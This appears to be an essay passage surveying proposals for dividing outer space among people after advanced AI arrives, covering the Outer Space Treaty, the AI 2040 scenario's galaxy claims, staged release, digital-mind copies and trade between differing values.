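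Existing law conflicts with dividing up space, at least among governments. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. In *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, O'Brien argues that no member country can claim exclusive ownership or use of any place or resource in space, because "Exclusion equals appropriation." On that reading, a country that surrounded the Sun with its own solar collectors would break the treaty. The United States reads the treaty more loosely, and a law it passed in 2015 lets its citizens own what they mine in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has stricter rules, but most countries haven't ratified it. As The Space Review explains, the conditions for mining therefore have to come from the Outer Space Treaty's general principles.

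O'Brien's title refers to the economist Elinor Ostrom's term for goods like fisheries, where what one user takes leaves less for others and it is hard to keep anyone out. That description fits asteroids today, but it fits a settled galaxy much less well if Millidge is right that defence is easy.

Scholars have mostly discussed mining near Earth. Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* (2026) compares two models. The philosopher James Schwartz would give mining rights to states, in a system modelled on the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates countries' use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The other model, which Ternier tends to prefer, follows the approach to deep-sea mining, in which an international body licenses miners and is supposed to share the benefits.

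Neither model would help much if a country wanted the whole solar system. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice, a short delay if it could then increase its energy supply a billionfold. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that delaying risky moves in space may take more agreement than countries can reach, and suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property there.

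### Dividing by bargaining power

If countries negotiated a division of space now, they would probably split it according to how strong they were. Spain and Portugal did something similar in 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, when they agreed on a line dividing the lands outside Christian Europe between them. They had almost no idea what those lands contained, and the people who lived there had no say. England and France later ignored the line.

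Bargaining power can change quickly when economies grow fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander supposes that advanced AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. A deal in the first year would split space in half, while a deal ten years later would give the United States about 90%. The faster-growing country would therefore want to wait, and the other would want to sign at once or slow its rival down.

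### The plan in AI 2040

Alexander was describing *AI 2040*, a much more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's AI chips, keep AI at about the level of top human experts for several years, and put off superintelligence until 2040.

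The division of space appears in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the team kept it out of the main text because they feared that talk of auctioning galaxies would make Washington policymakers uncomfortable.

In the epilogue, people receive claims on space and may trade them for things on Earth. Some sell their claims and others buy up galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI turns into permanent ownership of large parts of the universe. The epilogue also alludes to a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. Slavery and torture are illegal everywhere. The supplement suggests sending a nightwatchman with every probe to protect property.

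The supplement also raises alternatives. One is to make people wait before they can sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. The supplement warns against dividing space by bargaining power, because people who expected that would spend the most dangerous years of AI development manoeuvring for position instead of cooperating.

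A commenter on *AI 2040* asked why the delegates in the scenario don't have their superintelligent advisers work out the best possible civilisation before they negotiate a treaty. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was basically the right approach. The scenario included a particular division so that readers could picture an ending, but in practice its authors would leave most of this to the AI systems. The author who replied admitted that making AI systems good at philosophy might be very difficult.

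### What a larger share would buy

The main objection to the plan comes from a LessWrong post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*. Its author would be grateful for the scenario's future and rates it better than at least 95% of the futures they expect. But they reject the argument that a permanent underclass is acceptable because everyone in it would be rich by today's standards.

The post mainly argues that large shares provide more than luxuries. A second mansion adds little to anyone's life, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much negentropy as one, and a mind uses up negentropy for as long as it runs. Someone with one galaxy would therefore live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, and the difference would depend on who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

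All the energy the Sun will radiate, if it could be stored, would power one person at 100 watts for about 4 × 10³⁴ years. Half a galaxy of such stars would last one person about 2 × 10⁴⁵ years, and 500 galaxies would last a thousand times longer. The argument works for people who would still want another year after 10⁴⁵ of them, but not for those who would have had enough long before that, and nobody knows which group most people would be in. It also works for people who want to fill their territory with as many happy lives as possible.

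The author's second argument, which doesn't depend on lifespans, is that people who expect their holdings to freeze when advanced AI arrives will grab what they can before then. They will take reckless bets and fight any safety measure that delays their gains. *AI 2040* makes the same criticism of bargaining power, and that criticism seems to apply equally to a plan where present wealth can buy galaxies. The tenth set aside for altruists would hardly help, because people would learn to look altruistic.

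One commenter thought the post was too optimistic. "Property is power," they wrote, so large inequalities keep growing as the rich use their wealth to take more, for example by paying for laws that suit them. They thought only a society with roughly equal holdings could stay fair. The author agreed that inequality might keep growing but wanted to show that a permanent underclass would be bad even if it didn't. The objection is strong wherever rich and poor live under the same government. It is weaker between well-defended galaxies, because someone who owns a thousand can't easily take another person's only one.

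The whole debate assumes that human property survives the arrival of superintelligence, which Lermen denies in *on owning galaxies*.

### Claims that people may sell

The post compares the epilogue to Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the government gave ordinary Russians vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy.

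A commenter on *AI 2040* thought there wasn't enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority of people to sell their claims, each to nearly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Whether people would sell depends on how poor they are. About 3.2 billion people have a net worth below $10,000. Buying all their claims for $1,000 each would cost $3.2 trillion, less than 1% of the world's wealth, and would give the buyers 40% of the reachable universe.

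Alexander says that in the scenario the yearly payment to each citizen reaches $1.6 million by 2035, and somebody with that income has no need to sell half a galaxy for $1,000. So the plan removes poverty as a cause of the Russian outcome, provided that people in poor countries receive similar payments. But people may still not know what their claim is worth, which was the other cause. Half a galaxy that nobody can reach for a billion years may seem worthless to its owner. A waiting period would give people time to learn more.

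### Claims that nobody may sell

The reply proposes banning all sales of claims, as well as loans against them and thousand-year leases. People already can't sell their organs, their future Social Security benefits or themselves. A ban would prevent trades that both sides want, but the reply argues that a share determines how long its owner gets to live, so selling it resembles selling oneself into slavery. It also argues that nearly everyone would find some use for their galaxy, even if they only mined it and sent the output home.

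A ban would protect legal title better than it would protect control, since AI managers might still make all the decisions. A commenter raised the case of people who never enhance their minds, even over a million years. Enhanced people with much smarter advisers would probably look after their resources well, but the commenter wasn't sure what to do about those who refused. Forcing them to hand over their claims would defeat the purpose of the ban.

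The ban on sales would also have to cover promises. Even if Ann can't sell her galaxy to Bob, she can agree to use it as Bob wishes for the next trillion years. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also stop people from cooperating on how they use their shares.

### Releasing space in stages

The reply's other proposal is to leave most of space unallocated for now. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, perhaps in a way that reflected existing wealth if politics demanded it. They would give out each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick, later through some competition or civic process. If one round went badly, they could fix the rules before the next.

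The two versions of staged release differ enormously in how much they allocate at once. The first shell, extending 1,000 light-years, contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. *AI 2040* would release 400 million galaxies in its first tenth. The shells would also leave a long gap later on. The edge of the Milky Way is less than 100,000 light-years away and Andromeda is 2.5 million, so the more than 2,000 rounds in between would allocate only a few small galaxies.

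Waiting loses little at first. But if the intervals between tenths kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would not be allocated for 10 billion years, by which time, on Ord's figures, 80% of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach. People could avoid this by sending machines to occupy the galaxies and deciding later who owned the galaxies. Until then, whoever controlled the machines would hold most of the reachable galaxies.

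A proposal could also divide up only part of space. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that winning political support would require promising living people the whole universe. One millionth of the reachable galaxies would give each of them 50,000 stars.

### Who counts as one person

Equal shares require a list of the persons who get one, and digital minds can lengthen that list very quickly. Suppose someone moves their mind onto a computer that uses 20 watts, then doubles the number of copies 33 times. That makes more than 8 billion copies, and running 8 billion takes 160 billion watts, roughly 1% of the power humanity uses now. If each copy has a claim, the copies together have about half of all claims.

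A commenter on the reply thought the staged plan would quickly break because people could clone themselves between rounds or have huge numbers of offspring who shared their values, perhaps in secret. The author answered that all copies of one entity could count as a single person, and that forcing one's values on offspring who weren't copies might violate the universal rights in the *AI 2040* plan.

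Treating copies as one person works well at first but less well as they live apart. If a 40-year-old and her copy live apart for a thousand years, less than 4% of each one's memories will come from before they split. They would still have to share one claim, though they may disagree about everything. But if copies become separate people once they differ enough, anyone can get more claims by making copies that differ just enough. The rule about offspring has a similar gap, because it is hard to say when an upbringing, or the design of a new mind, amounts to force.

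Dividing everything once, among people on a list that then closes, avoids most of these problems. Someone who later made a thousand copies of themselves would have to support them from the original share, so copying would bring no extra claims. Fixing each person's fraction of every later stage at the start could make staged release safe in the same way, but it would remove much of the freedom to correct mistakes, which was the reason for having stages.

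A closed list also leaves out minds that don't exist yet, and most minds in the future will probably be digital. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), warn that a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human population does in centuries. If new minds kept appearing until their income was barely enough to live on, no amount of support would satisfy all their claims. Shulman and Bostrom also think some digital minds might gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. Dividing resources equally among all minds might therefore leave humans with almost nothing, but nearly everyone who could benefit might be left out if only humans received a share.

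### Trade between people who want different things

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise based on comparing three divisions of resources: humans get everything, digital minds get everything, or digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would consider the third division 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as the first, because 0.01% of such a large total would still make them extremely rich. Both sides would therefore benefit from giving up some chance of getting everything in return for a better chance of the third division.

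The compromise works because the two sides want different amounts of resources. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this idea in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to agree about what is best, but think trade could produce a very good future even if few people aimed for one.

Suppose that 99 people out of 100 care about a comfortable life near home, and one wants to create as many happy minds as possible. Each has half a distant galaxy and an equal share of the Sun's output. The one person offers his share of the Sun for the others' 99 half-galaxies. The others each get about 1% more sunlight in return for something they didn't care about, and he goes from half a galaxy to 50. Whether this outcome is good depends on his values, because someone who wanted to make paperclips could make the same trade.

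Trade helps less when two parties each want as much as possible of different things. If one wants happy minds and the other wants beautiful ones, each can fill half of space and get half of what it wants. But if minds that are both happy and beautiful are 80% as good by each party's standard as its ideal minds, filling all of space with them gives each party 80%. A paperclip maximiser and a person who wants happy minds probably could not find a similar compromise.

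A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicted that their own selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving nearly all the remaining resources for other minds. But the reply to *AI 2040* implies that anyone who wants to live as long as possible would always have a use for another galaxy. The potential gains from trade therefore depend on how many people want this. A ban on selling shares would protect those people from selling too early, but it would prevent most of the gains for everybody else.

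Without nightwatchmen, distant traders could also cheat easily. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth runs computers full of simple pleasure for Andy in Andromeda, and Andy runs copies of Earl in exchange. The two kinds of computation would probably look much alike from space. Even if Earl found out that Andy had never run the copies, he would have spent 2 million years running Andy's computations for nothing. They could avoid the delay by trading territory that both could inspect.

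### Fanatics and dictators

Equal shares would also go to people whose plans horrify others. One commenter on *AI 2040* objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics. Another answered that the plan bans slavery and torture and might add a right to leave. This commenter added that Europeans once fought constant wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate one another turned out better than most other deals. The first commenter replied that tolerance doesn't always turn out well, citing what the American withdrawal from Afghanistan meant for Afghan women.

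The second commenter also doubted that dogmatic settlers would stay equally dogmatic for more than a few thousand years. Wei Dai asked what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful. One person among billions would surely try it, and others would copy them to prove their loyalty. The reply was that few people would be both that orthodox and that strategic, but Dai's process only requires people to imitate each other. He seems right. Religious change on Earth has mostly happened because people died and their children thought differently, and neither has to happen at technological maturity. Leaving might also be difficult, since it would take a ship that the galaxy's owner couldn't stop.

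Another proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, where their wishes agreed. This would make dividing space between rival creeds less important. But people often object that after a thousand years of thought, they might want things that seem alien to them now.

Dictatorships make dividing space harder, because one person's values could govern a whole country's share. If governments divided space by population, China would get about 17%, or nearly 700 million galaxies, and its ruler might decide forever what happened there. Giving claims to individuals would help only if the state couldn't force its citizens to sign them over. *How to make the future better* warns that democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers.

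Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and giving any new global agreement an explicit end date. An end date would be most useful before anyone settled other galaxies, because a dictator who already held 700 million well-defended galaxies could probably keep them after the agreement expired.
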